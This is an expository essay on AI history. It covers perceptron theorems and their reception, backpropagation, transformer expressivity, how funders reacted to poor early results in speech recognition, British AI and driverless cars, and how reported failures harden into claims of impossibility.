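A figure is connected if its black points form a single piece. Detecting this on a 100 × 100 retina requires association units that each receive many hundreds of points. For perceptrons whose association units each receive points from only a small disc of the retina, the proof is the exclusive-or argument again. It uses a disconnected figure that is too long for any disc to reach both ends. Altering either end connects the figure, but altering both disconnects it again. Because no disc reaches both ends, altering the left end adds the same amount a to the weighted sum whatever the right end looks like, and altering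 the right end likewise adds a fixed amount b. To classify the first three figures correctly, the original sum s must not exceed the threshold, but s + a and s + b must. Both a and b are therefore positive, so s + a + b also exceeds the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both ends altered as connected.

A perceptron can still compute parity and connectedness if its association units may receive the whole retina. The theorems are about the resources this requires, and they assume one layer of adjustable weights, no loops, and association units that are limited in how many points they receive or how wide an area they cover. Without that limit, parity is easy. For a retina of n points, n hidden threshold units are enough if each receives the whole retina. The first fires when at least one point is black, the second when at least two are, and so on, and their output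 weights alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. The total is 1 for an odd number of black points and 0 for an even number, and no weight is larger than 1.

The book also proves a positive result, that a perceptron of order 4 can compute the number of pieces in a picture minus the number of holes, on a retina of any size.

### The guess about more layers

Minsky and Papert said very little about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to these networks. Their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension would be "sterile", but they thought it important for researchers to explain or refute this. They also said that someone might still discover a powerful convergence theorem.

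Minsky and Papert's judgement was more careful than Bar-Hillel's remark about every "imaginable program", since they labelled it as intuitive and invited others to refute it. But it came after more than two hundred pages of mathematics, which probably made it seem more authoritative.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed the book in 1970. He complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure, because perceptron researchers were more interested in networks with several layers and feedback. He also pointed out that people are bad at these tasks. Nobody can see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and the book's cover showed two patterns, only one of them connected, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. This reply is fair if the aim is to model human vision, as Rosenblatt's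 was, but less convincing for anyone who wants a useful machine, because Minsky and Papert had shown that an ordinary serial program can check connectedness with very little memory.

### Three projects and a missing training rule

Experience in the 1960s gave the guess some support. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran used interviews with many of the people involved to reconstruct what happened to the three main American projects.

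Rosenblatt's work on perceptrons began with a great deal of publicity. At a demonstration in July 1958, a simulated perceptron correctly reported whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 out of 100 trials, and the *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected later models to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. But the perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its retina. It could learn to tell triangles from squares if they always appeared in nearly the same place, but it could not recognise that a square on the left and a square on the right were the same shape. Rosenblatt admitted this. In 1962 he listed fifteen unsolved problems, and was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising spatial relations. He also experimented with additional layers, but lacked an efficient way to train the earlier connections.

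At Stanford University, the engineer Bernard Widrow built the Madaline, in which several threshold units voted and the majority decided the output. When the majority was wrong, the training procedure adjusted whichever incorrect unit was easiest to correct. This worked because the voting rule was fixed, so it was clear what the units should have output. When Widrow's group replaced the fixed vote with an adjustable second layer, they had some success with a small network of three units feeding into a fourth, but found no general training rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

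The Stanford Research Institute's machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights and a set of optical masks to pick out features. In one test, researchers trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols from 15 categories. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes through the slides, when the projector broke and training stopped. They measured its performance only on the slides it had trained on. The cause of the errors was not established. The fault might have been in the masks, the single trained layer or the interrupted training, and about 70 out of 75 is not a terrible score. Olazaran found the reports on Minos so incomplete that he could hardly judge how well it worked.

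All three groups ran into the same obstacle, though. An output unit is trained by comparing its output with the correct answer, but the training examples specify only the final answer, not what each hidden unit should have done. Threshold units make the problem worse, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, and then the output can't be used to tell whether the change was in the right direction.

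### How a limited result became a verdict

Olazaran uses two ideas from the sociology of science to explain what happened next. *Interpretative flexibility* means that scientists can, in principle, always read the same evidence in more than one way. *Closure* happens when they settle on one reading and stop arguing. In this case everybody agreed that single-layer perceptrons were limited and that nobody could train deeper ones. Block saw this as a reason to work on deeper networks, whose potential he called "still mostly unexplored", while Minsky and Papert saw it as a reason to do something else.

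Olazaran thinks their reading won largely because they had stronger allies. Minsky was a leader of symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence with programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded large symbolic AI groups at MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which also had the best access to computers. Rosenblatt depended on the Office of Naval Research, whose grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 the neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" without seeming to get anywhere, and that he and Papert then tried to work out what such machines could do.

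The dates make it hard to blame the book itself for the collapse:

- In 1963 the editors of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, left out neural networks because they could barely see any progress in the field.
- Around 1965 Widrow's group turned to adaptive antennas, and its training rule for single units later went into modems and echo cancellers.
- By 1966 the Minos group had run out of money, hired a student of Minsky's to teach them the programming language LISP, and started work on a robot.

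Marvin Denicoff, who helped fund AI research at the Office of Naval Research, was also certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money well before 1969. But he doubted that more money would necessarily have led to more progress.

But Minsky had been making his arguments since long before the book. He had published several of them in 1961 and had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. Charles Rosen, who led the Minos project, said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Widrow, by contrast, said he left because he couldn't train layered networks, and he considered the book's theorems irrelevant to the machines he had been building. Olazaran describes the book as the last push in a controversy that was already going against neural networks, which seems about right.

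By 1969 Rosenblatt's group was the only one of the three still working on perceptrons, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. A few researchers continued through the 1970s, with Europe relatively stronger than before. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach. That absence is weak evidence if the competitors had lost their funding. The lack of progress in machine translation after ALPAC was weak evidence for the same reason.

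Olazaran claims more than the evidence requires when he insists that technical superiority is always the result of the closure of a controversy and never its cause. The failure to train hidden layers was real, and someone with no stake in the argument would have noticed it in 1965. But they could not have known from that failure whether a method for training them was ten years away or didn't exist.

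### Papert and Minsky look back

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White. He wrote that their book "was read as proving" that neural networks were dead as models of the mind, though they had demonstrated much less. He admitted to "some hostility" and to annoyance that money and effort were going into what he considered misleading attempts at practical applications. But he said that they had mainly wanted to find out which tasks perceptrons were good for, and that more than half of the book consisted of findings in the perceptron's favour. He blamed the misreading on a culture in which AI researchers wanted one mechanism for all of intelligence, and so took any proof that a mechanism was bad at something as counting against it altogether.

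This is a plausible account of how readers took the book, but it is rather generous to Minsky and Papert. In a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, written before neural networks became respectable again, Jeremy Bernstein wrote that they had set out to kill the perceptron, "or, at least, to establish its limitations". Minsky told him that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". Minsky thought the book had been too good, because it left nothing for students to do.

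Minsky never accepted that later work had overcome the problem. In *The problem with perceptrons*, a video interview from January 2011, he said that the networks he had studied could not count the objects in a picture, and that a machine needs internal loops to do so. He called it a "false rumor" that training them slightly differently would get round this. He was right that a new training rule cannot change what a given network can represent, but the researchers he was criticising had also changed the network by adding hidden layers. He also said that nobody had made progress on the limits of layered networks without loops, but theoretical computer scientists had been proving results about them since the 1980s.

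### Training the hidden layers

The missing training rule was back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. For a network with one hidden layer, a single training step goes like this:

1. Run the input through the network to get the hidden units' outputs, hⱼ, and the final output, y.
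2. Compare y with the target, t, and calculate the output unit's error signal, δ = (y − t) · y(1 − y). The factor y(1 − y) is the slope of the curve at that point.
3. Calculate an error signal for each hidden unit, δⱼ = δ · vⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ), where vⱼ is the weight of its connection to the output.
4. Move each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to and the strength of the signal it carried.

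In step 3, the rule calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the final error, so nobody has to specify what the unit should have done. Researchers in the 1960s lacked such a rule.

A network with hidden units then learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations of the four possible inputs. Papert asked whether to be impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. He suspected that the new theories rested on toy problems and would not hold up when the networks grew. This worry was reasonable in 1988 but has proved badly wrong, because today's language models are many-layered networks trained with back-propagation. Papert also said that the experiments would have run easily on the computers of 1970. If so, slow hardware was not what had held the field back. Control engineers were using similar mathematics by then, and Paul Werbos tried without success to introduce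 such a method to neural network research in the 1970s.

Minsky and Papert were right on one point, that back-propagation has no equivalent of Rosenblatt's guarantee, so it can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist.

Networks with many layers continued to train badly for years, and this time researchers found out why. The slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is never more than ¼, and step 3 multiplies by another slope at every layer. With weights near 1, passing back through ten layers shrinks an error signal to at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size, so the early layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed these *vanishing gradients* in his 1991 thesis. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio traced much of the difficulty to the shape of the curve and the size of the random initial weights.

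Kaiming He and colleagues ran an especially clean test in 2015. Their units passed positive sums on unchanged and output 0 for negative ones, which halved the variance of the signal at every layer under Glorot and Bengio's recipe for the starting weights. After 30 layers, the signal would be about 1/33,000 of its original size. To compensate, they doubled the variance of the starting weights, then trained the same 30-layer network both ways. It learned only with the new starting weights, which established that the old ones had caused the failure. Anyone who had seen only the first run might have concluded that 30 layers were too many.

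### What can a transformer do in one pass?

There is now a similar argument about the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. To produce one token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that threshold circuits of constant depth can simulate everything a transformer computes in one pass. These circuits are networks of threshold units like those in the exclusive-or example. They have a fixed number of layers, and their number of units grows no faster than some power of the input length. The proof assumes that the transformer's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input length.

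Parity is easy for such a circuit, as the construction with alternating weights shows. Theorists suspect that the difficulty lies in tasks that seem to need many steps in sequence. Suppose somebody shuffles five cups again and again, and the input lists every shuffle. Most theorists believe that no constant-depth threshold circuit can work out the final order for lists of every length, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can do it in one pass either. The same applies to telling whether a route exists between two points in a network of links, a task related to Minsky and Papert's connectedness problem.

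The limits change when the model can write a chain of thought before answering. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can track the cups by writing down their order after every shuffle. With a polynomial number of steps and some small changes to the standard design, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, which gives it the loop that Minsky said in 2011 a counting machine would need.

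The limit on a single pass still holds, and it matters for a model that has to answer immediately. But it doesn't apply to a chatbot that writes thousands of tokens before it answers, just as the theorems in *Perceptrons* didn't apply to the layered networks that Widrow wanted to train. Researchers are still working out which tasks need the intermediate steps, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) addresses that question. The more optimistic theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a real model will write every step correctly.

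## How have research funders responded to poor early results?

Funders have usually responded to poor early results by spending less. Bell Laboratories halted its speech recognition research in about 1969, the American defence agency ARPA declined to renew a speech programme in 1976, and British support for artificial intelligence fell after a critical report in 1973. ARPA, by then called DARPA, did the opposite in 2004. It had offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross part of the Mojave Desert, and it doubled the prize after every entrant failed.

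### Pierce and the phonetic typewriter

In 1969, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who had chaired ALPAC, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" He wrote in the abstract (reprinted in IEEE's *Speech Rec*, 2021) that general-purpose recognition "seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition was "severely limited". He estimated that the best systems got 95% of words right, with small vocabularies and few speakers, and he saw no economically sound use for them. At 95% accuracy, a system gets every word of a ten-word sentence right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), if errors are independent.

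Pierce also offered an explanation, based on an example that Furui (2015) repeats in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a retrospective that borrows Pierce's title. On a noisy train, a native speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Pierce inferred that people guess what somebody said from a general sense of the conversation, rather than hearing each sound or word distinctly. He concluded that a machine that types whatever anyone says is "simply impossible" unless it has "an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to those of a native speaker".

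Pierce's argument resembles Bar-Hillel's about the box in the pen, but it is more careful because Pierce did not say that no machine could have the knowledge. Its weakness is the word "comparable", because listeners' use of a great deal of knowledge doesn't show how much of it a typewriter needs.

Pierce also criticized the researchers' methods. In Furui's summary, he said that they had learned nothing basic, clear or certain, and that their work amounted to experience rather than experiment.

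John McCarthy, who ran Stanford University's AI laboratory, kept a November 1969 draft of a reply to Pierce, which survives in SAILDART (1969), an archive of the laboratory's computer files. The drafters began by explaining that Pierce deserved an answer more for his position in the "research support establishment" than for his arguments. They accepted that typing standard English often requires understanding, but said it was not yet clear how much a program could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone. They also noted that a computer taking spoken commands already has information about which commands make sense.

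The drafters estimated that the best systems could recognise 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, and agreed that this was "not good enough". But unlike Pierce, who had judged existing systems, they also described what would have to change. They thought that computers ten times as powerful, a few years' work on the programs, and a screen showing the words the machine had recognised might make speech useful for jobs such as controlling a shared computer.

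They largely gave in on method. They admitted that experimental results were often unclear, frequently through the experimenter's own fault, and urged researchers to plan experiments so that "more will be learned than just whether the method worked".

Bell Laboratories stopped the speech recognition research anyway. According to Furui, it resumed a few years later, when Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT, which had continued its own programme. Furui is sympathetic to Pierce's views. When someone asked him, after twenty years in the field, how long human-level recognition would take, he said another twenty years. Twenty-five years later, he thought machines were useful but still not as good as human listeners, and that researchers should give more attention to how people predict what they are about to hear.

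### A thousand words in five years

ARPA went ahead with speech research in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) records how Bill Woods, who led one of the projects, remembered the experts' answer. They told ARPA that they could not do it in three years, but had a good chance of recognising 1,000 words in five if speakers kept to an artificial grammar. Roberts committed $3 million a year and intended to follow this with another five-year project.

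Early in the programme, researchers ran experiments that bear on Pierce's explanation. They asked people to read spectrograms, which are pictures of how the energy in a sound is spread across frequencies over time. Working from the shapes alone, the readers got about 25% of the sounds wrong, even though they could list several possibilities. Then a computer searched the vocabulary for words that fitted their partial descriptions, and the readers chose the ones that made sense together. They identified 96% of the words this way, and nearly all the errors were confusions between "a" and "the".

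The two error rates aren't strictly comparable, since one counts sounds and the other counts words. Still, the experiments support Pierce's view that sound alone is not enough, and they suggest that a word list and some sense of the sentence can make up much of the difference. The readers supplied that sense, so it was still unknown whether a program could.

The programme's most successful system was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre built at Carnegie Mellon University under Raj Reddy. Its design combined the best features of two earlier programs and added some shortcuts for speed and accuracy. Hearsay-I kept its knowledge of sounds, grammar and meaning in separate modules and followed the most promising guess first. It got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon put everything into one network and searched every path through it, which cut the error rate to 51% but made it five to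 ten times slower. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), analysed which design choices had mattered in each. Harpy then worked as follows:

1. Before anyone speaks, a program compiles the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciations into a network in which every path is one way of saying one permitted sentence.
2. Harpy divides the incoming speech into short segments and compares them with stored templates of the speaker's sounds.
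3. After each segment, it keeps the best path so far and its near rivals, and discards the rest.
4. At the end, it reports the best surviving path.

Step 3 is called beam search. In Harpy's test, an average of 33 words could come next at any point, which gives about 33⁶, or 1.3 billion, possible six-word sentences. A program that keeps only the best 100 partial sentences after each word has to score fewer than 15,000 partial sentences in total. It may throw away the right answer early, but it doesn't have to go back and start again.

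Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, compared the result with the original targets:

| | Target | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many | Three men, two women |
| Room | Quiet | Computer terminal room |
| Errors of meaning | Under 10% | 5% |
| Instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | 28 million |

Reddy, who led the winning group, called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. The National Research Council explains that nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and that some people, including managers at the agency, thought the programme had missed its objectives. The two accounts also differ on the targets, with Reddy listing "many speakers" and the Council describing a limited number of people.

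The main difficulty was the artificial grammar. The plan allowed it, so Harpy met the target as written, but a grammar that permits only 33 next words is far from ordinary English. Reddy's figures for another system, Hearsay-II, indicate roughly how much the simple grammar helped. Hearsay-II got the meaning wrong in 16% of sentences with Harpy's grammar and the same 1,011 words, and in 26% with a more complex grammar. Harpy could not be expected to keep its 5% error rate outside its small language either.

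The agency ended the programme without funding the second five years. The timing suggests that the argument over the tests doesn't fully explain this decision. In November 1975, ten months before Harpy's demonstration, Major Carlstrom of ARPA told the Speech Understanding Workshop that funding was "reaching a very strained point" and that the agency would probably find it hard to continue at the same level. The dispute presumably made it harder to argue for an exception.

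IBM and other companies carried on with speech research. When DARPA returned to the field on a large scale in 1984, it agreed the evaluation methods with researchers beforehand and held annual tests on common material. The National Research Council credits these tests with spreading successful techniques quickly, but says they may also have narrowed the range of approaches. Spicer (2021) writes in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* that in 1987 Kai-Fu Lee combined Harpy's beam search with Dragon's statistical models to make SPHINX, which could recognise continuous speech without being trained on each speaker.

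In 1997 Dragon Systems, founded by two of Reddy's former students, sold a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary. The program used statistics about which words tend to follow each other. These captured far less than a native speaker knows, but many customers found the program good enough. Pierce was right that machines needed to predict words, but he greatly overestimated how well they had to understand the words.

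### Lighthill's three categories

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outside opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading about the field and writing to researchers. The Council published his survey with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

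Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or work out the structure of chemicals. Category B, "building robots", covered machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that stack imaginary blocks or play games. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought automation and brain research had made respectable if disappointing progress. Robot building was supposed to connect the two, and he judged that it had failed.

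Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 10 options at each step, there are 10¹⁰ possible plans of ten steps, and a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. He argued that programs did well only when people had put in a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject, so the intelligence was mostly human. He applied this argument even to Terry Winograd's much-admired program, which conversed about blocks on a table. The program was slow and needed a large computer even for this very small world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent its methods from being extended to a much wider one.

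Lighthill's explanation, the combinatorial explosion, was plausible, but he did not establish that it caused every failure he listed. Theorem-proving programs did run out of time as the number of possible deductions grew. But robots that coordinated a camera and a hand had engineering problems too, and the systems for recognising ordinary speech, on which he said money had been "wholly wasted", also had poor models of sound. Harpy, a speech recognition system, soon showed that a program could control one such explosion, at least within a restricted language, by using beam search to abandon unpromising paths.

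The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that much of their work was about finding heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the search. He wrote that "one simply cannot know at this stage" whether these could cope with very large bodies of knowledge. Sutherland also rejected the idea that robot building was a bridge between the other two categories of AI research. He called it basic research into how any mechanism could behave intelligently, and credited it with most of the ideas the other two used. But he thought Britain had little first-class work of this kind and was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, so even he advised against spending £1 million on it at once.

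Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill and thought some of the ideas Sutherland claimed for AI were much older. He warned the Council against treating "artificial intelligence" as a single thing to support or reject. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted the criticism of AI as technology, but defended it as a way to write theories of the mind precisely enough to test.

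McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific subject, the structure of problems and of the information needed to solve them. He argued that this structure is much the same whether a person or a machine solves the problem. But he also criticized the field as harshly as Pierce had. He said much of its work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes a paper without explaining how the program works. He complained that reports of computer chess tournaments printed the games with no analysis of why a program had missed the right move.

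Lighthill noted that the best chess programs played only as well as a good club player. McCarthy bet £250 on an improvement by 1978 and lost. He also expected that master-level play would require programs to recognise patterns on the board, because better searching would not be enough. But in 1983 a machine called Belle reached master level mainly by searching very fast, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with still faster searching and a carefully tuned scoring rule. Chess programs can skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, which at best reduces the number of positions they must examine from N to roughly √N. This shortcut and much faster computers helped programs improve greatly despite the combinatorial explosion.

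Lighthill's main forecast was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He refused to speculate beyond 2000. He reported a consensus that nobody would build a highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge before then, which proved correct.

Lighthill made no costed recommendations in the published report, so the Science Research Council still had to decide what to do. An introduction to the archived report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders. Research continued, but nobody tried to start another major programme until 1982. According to this usual account, the report brought on a British "AI winter".

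Historians disagree about how much of this to attribute to Lighthill's evidence. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that Lighthill was applying his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. On this reading, he would have judged robot building harshly even if its results had been somewhat better. Agar also found that the Council had given Lighthill, supposedly an independent reviewer, a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as "quite a strong" one.

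Local politics also mattered. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar cites, found that Edinburgh's AI researchers had attracted hostility from departments with heavier teaching loads. Donald Michie, their best-known figure and the fourth person to reply to Lighthill, still complained years later that the report was hasty and its author unqualified. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to move Michie aside. Neither man was impartial. The report evidently harmed British AI for some years, but the council was already worried about costs and quarrels and might have cut back without it.

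### The race across the desert

Lighthill had cited automatic aircraft landing as a success for conventional engineering. McCarthy answered that an aircraft lands on a clear, straight runway with radio signals to guide it, and that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment was much harder. He wrote that driving would "definitely require AI techniques" and that these were not nearly ready.

In March 2004, DARPA tested how ready driverless vehicles were with a race over about 142 miles of desert tracks between Barstow, California, and Primm, Nevada. Fifteen vehicles qualified. *Popular Science* called the event "DARPA's Debacle in the Desert" after none of them got further than 7.4 miles. Carnegie Mellon's converted Humvee, Sandstorm, went that far before it cut a hairpin bend and got stuck on an embankment.

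The other vehicles failed in different ways. One got stuck on a rock the size of a football. Another stopped on a steep hill because it didn't apply enough throttle, and a third drove through a fence and could not get back. A large truck kept sensing bushes beside the road and backing away from them. These observations don't strictly establish causes, but they gave the engineers specific faults to work on, and nothing suggested that the same obstacle had stopped every vehicle.

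There were other reasons not to treat the failure as strong evidence that the goal was unachievable. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan had steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, although a person worked the pedals and the roads were mostly highways. The 2004 teams were new to the task, and Sandstorm had rolled over in testing shortly before the race and damaged its sensors. A first attempt was therefore likely to fail whether or not the goal was achievable.

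DARPA raised the prize to $2 million and held another race in October 2005, over about 132 miles. Of the 23 vehicles, 22 went further than Sandstorm had in 2004, and five finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, eleven minutes ahead of Sandstorm in second place.

In 2006, Sebastian Thrun and colleagues explained what had made their car Stanley work. Lasers on its roof measured the height of the ground ahead, and its software looked for sudden differences in height. But the car pitched as it drove over bumps. An error of half a degree in its estimated angle makes a point 20 metres away seem about 17 centimetres higher or lower, enough to make flat ground look like an obstacle. The team changed the software to allow for errors that grow with the time between two laser readings. To set its parameters, they had a person drive the car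 and treated the ground under the wheels as safe. In their test, the share of clear ground mistaken for obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. Because they compared two methods on the same data, this is good evidence that ignoring these errors had caused the false obstacles.

The lasers could find obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which limited the car's safe speed to around 25 miles an hour. To see further, the software learned the colour of ground the lasers had just found safe and looked for it in the camera image, out to about 70 metres. When the road ahead looked doubtful, the car slowed down.

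Stanley had not raced in 2004, so these tests explain its success better than they explain the earlier failures. Sandstorm raced both times, but between the races its team changed the sensors and software and tested it much more. The route also changed, and the number of teams applying rose from 106 to 195. Better technology surely caused most of the improvement, but comparing the two races can't show which changes mattered.

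### What separated the decisions

Pierce and Lighthill each offered an explanation for a whole field's poor results, but neither proposed an experiment to test it. Lowerre and the Stanford team could compare particular design choices and see what to keep and what to change. This helped the engineers, but it didn't always get them funding. ARPA let its speech programme lapse even though Harpy's builders understood their system well.

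DARPA had an easier decision in 2004 because trying again was cheap. It paid the prize only to a winner, and the teams and their sponsors covered most of the cost of the vehicles. Another five years of speech research at the old rate would have cost $15 million whatever the results. Success was also easier to judge by a finish line than by a thousand-word vocabulary, although reaching the finish line in an empty desert is little evidence that a vehicle can drive through a city.

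Whether withdrawing was a mistake depends partly on the funder. General dictation software reached ordinary customers 28 years after Pierce's letter, so a telephone company that wanted a return within five or ten years lost little by stopping in 1969. The world also lost little, because NTT, ARPA and IBM were willing to fund the research. British AI researchers had fewer alternatives when their main funder lost confidence.

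Four cases are far too few to support a rule, such as that funders should continue when engineers can name specific faults. Three of these funders withdrew and one persisted, so any feature present only in the 2004 race, or absent only there, will seem to explain the difference. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, a randomly chosen one has a one in eight chance of perfectly separating the case where the funder persisted from the other three. A historian who considers ten independent features has a 1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74% chance of finding at least one that does.

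The cases are also famous because speech recognition and driverless cars eventually worked, which makes the doubters look short-sighted and DARPA look bold. If both technologies had failed, the doubters might now look prudent and DARPA wasteful. Funders have also stopped many projects that would never have succeeded, but hardly anyone writes the history of those projects. And no one can test whether dictation would have arrived sooner if Bell Laboratories had stayed in the field in the 1970s.

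## How does "it failed" become "it cannot be done"?

The change usually happens in several steps. A researcher reports that a system failed a test, a second researcher cites the result without naming the system, a third restates it in the present tense, and someone who has read only the third concludes that the thing can't be done. ALPAC's qualifiers "immediate" and "predictable" were lost in roughly this way. Several studies describe steps in this process, but only one looked at papers about AI. The others come from biomedicine, psychology and the history of nuclear missiles, so applying them to claims about AI is an inference.

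### Old systems cited as current ones

In his study of AI papers, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman of New York University collected cases in which language technology researchers described the best systems as less capable than the evidence supported. He called this underclaiming.

His clearest case starts with a 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. Programs were then doing well on SQuAD, a benchmark in which a program reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question about it. Jia and Liang added a sentence to these paragraphs that looked relevant but wasn't. In one example, a program had to name the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and it correctly answered John Elway. After they added that quarterback Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean. Such sentences misled people much less often.

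In 2020 the linguist Tal Linzen cited this result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", whose behaviour he called unpredictable and unlike that of people when the test differs from the training examples. But Jia and Liang's programs were older than pretraining, the practice of first training a network on a large amount of general text. Bowman set the best of them beside two later systems. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, out of 100:

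| System | Year | Original questions | Worst of several added sentences | One added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the hardest version, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. XLNet still scored 20 points lower when the sentences were added, so Linzen's statement was probably still true of the systems of 2020. But he cited no evidence about those systems, and his readers could not tell that the weakness was shrinking fast.

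Delays in publication make this kind of mistake easy. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, five studied only BERT, and the median lag was nearly three years. On one set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa, which researchers could have used with hardly any change to their methods, scored 96%. The lag is understandable because careful analysis takes time, but it means that anyone surveying the field will find the successes of the newest systems next to the failures of systems several years older.

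Bowman also pointed out that developers try to reproduce a model's successes in the next generation and eliminate its failures. A reported failure therefore goes out of date sooner than a reported success. As a rule of thumb, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* recommends stating what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was meant to trick it.

The last condition can change what a score means. If a program answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and a researcher makes a new test from the ten it got wrong, the program will score 0% on the new test. A careful person could be given a 0% in the same way, because people also sometimes disagree with the majority answer. Researchers build tests from a model's errors, and these are useful for finding weaknesses, but Bowman found papers that cited the scores as if they measured an ability. One paper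 concluded from such scores that language models do not take negation into account.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot in principle learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between language and something outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition. But under the same definition, a program that translated perfectly using a detailed internal model of the world would have no access to meaning if it had learned everything from text. Bowman also found that later authors cited Bender and Koller as if they had shown that language models do badly at particular tasks. Two of them used the argument to justify a new training technique, which by that argument could not have helped, because their models still learned only from text.

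### Is this a reaction to hype?

Bowman thought that researchers understate what AI can do largely because they overcorrect for exaggeration by companies and the press. Some may also hope that stressing a system's limits will discourage people from using it harmfully, but he expected this to backfire. An employer who finds that a program sorts job applications well has little reason to trust people who say it doesn't understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warning that it is biased.

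Readers of an early draft accepted Bowman's cases but doubted that the motive was to combat hype. They replied that academics understate earlier work in many fields that have no hype to fight. Someone who proposes a new method benefits if the old ones look bad, and someone who writes a long survey may copy a description that is several years old. One of the papers Bowman criticised had cited Jia and Liang to introduce a cure for the weakness they reported. That would be an odd way to combat hype, because the paper also claimed that its own system worked.

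Delphi, a program for judging everyday moral questions, is a good example of the ordinary motive. In 2021 its developers reported that it agreed with people about 91% of the time, compared with 52% for the language model GPT-3, and concluded that size alone does not give a language model human values. But GPT-3 scored 52% with no examples of the task, and about 84% when the developers gave it some.

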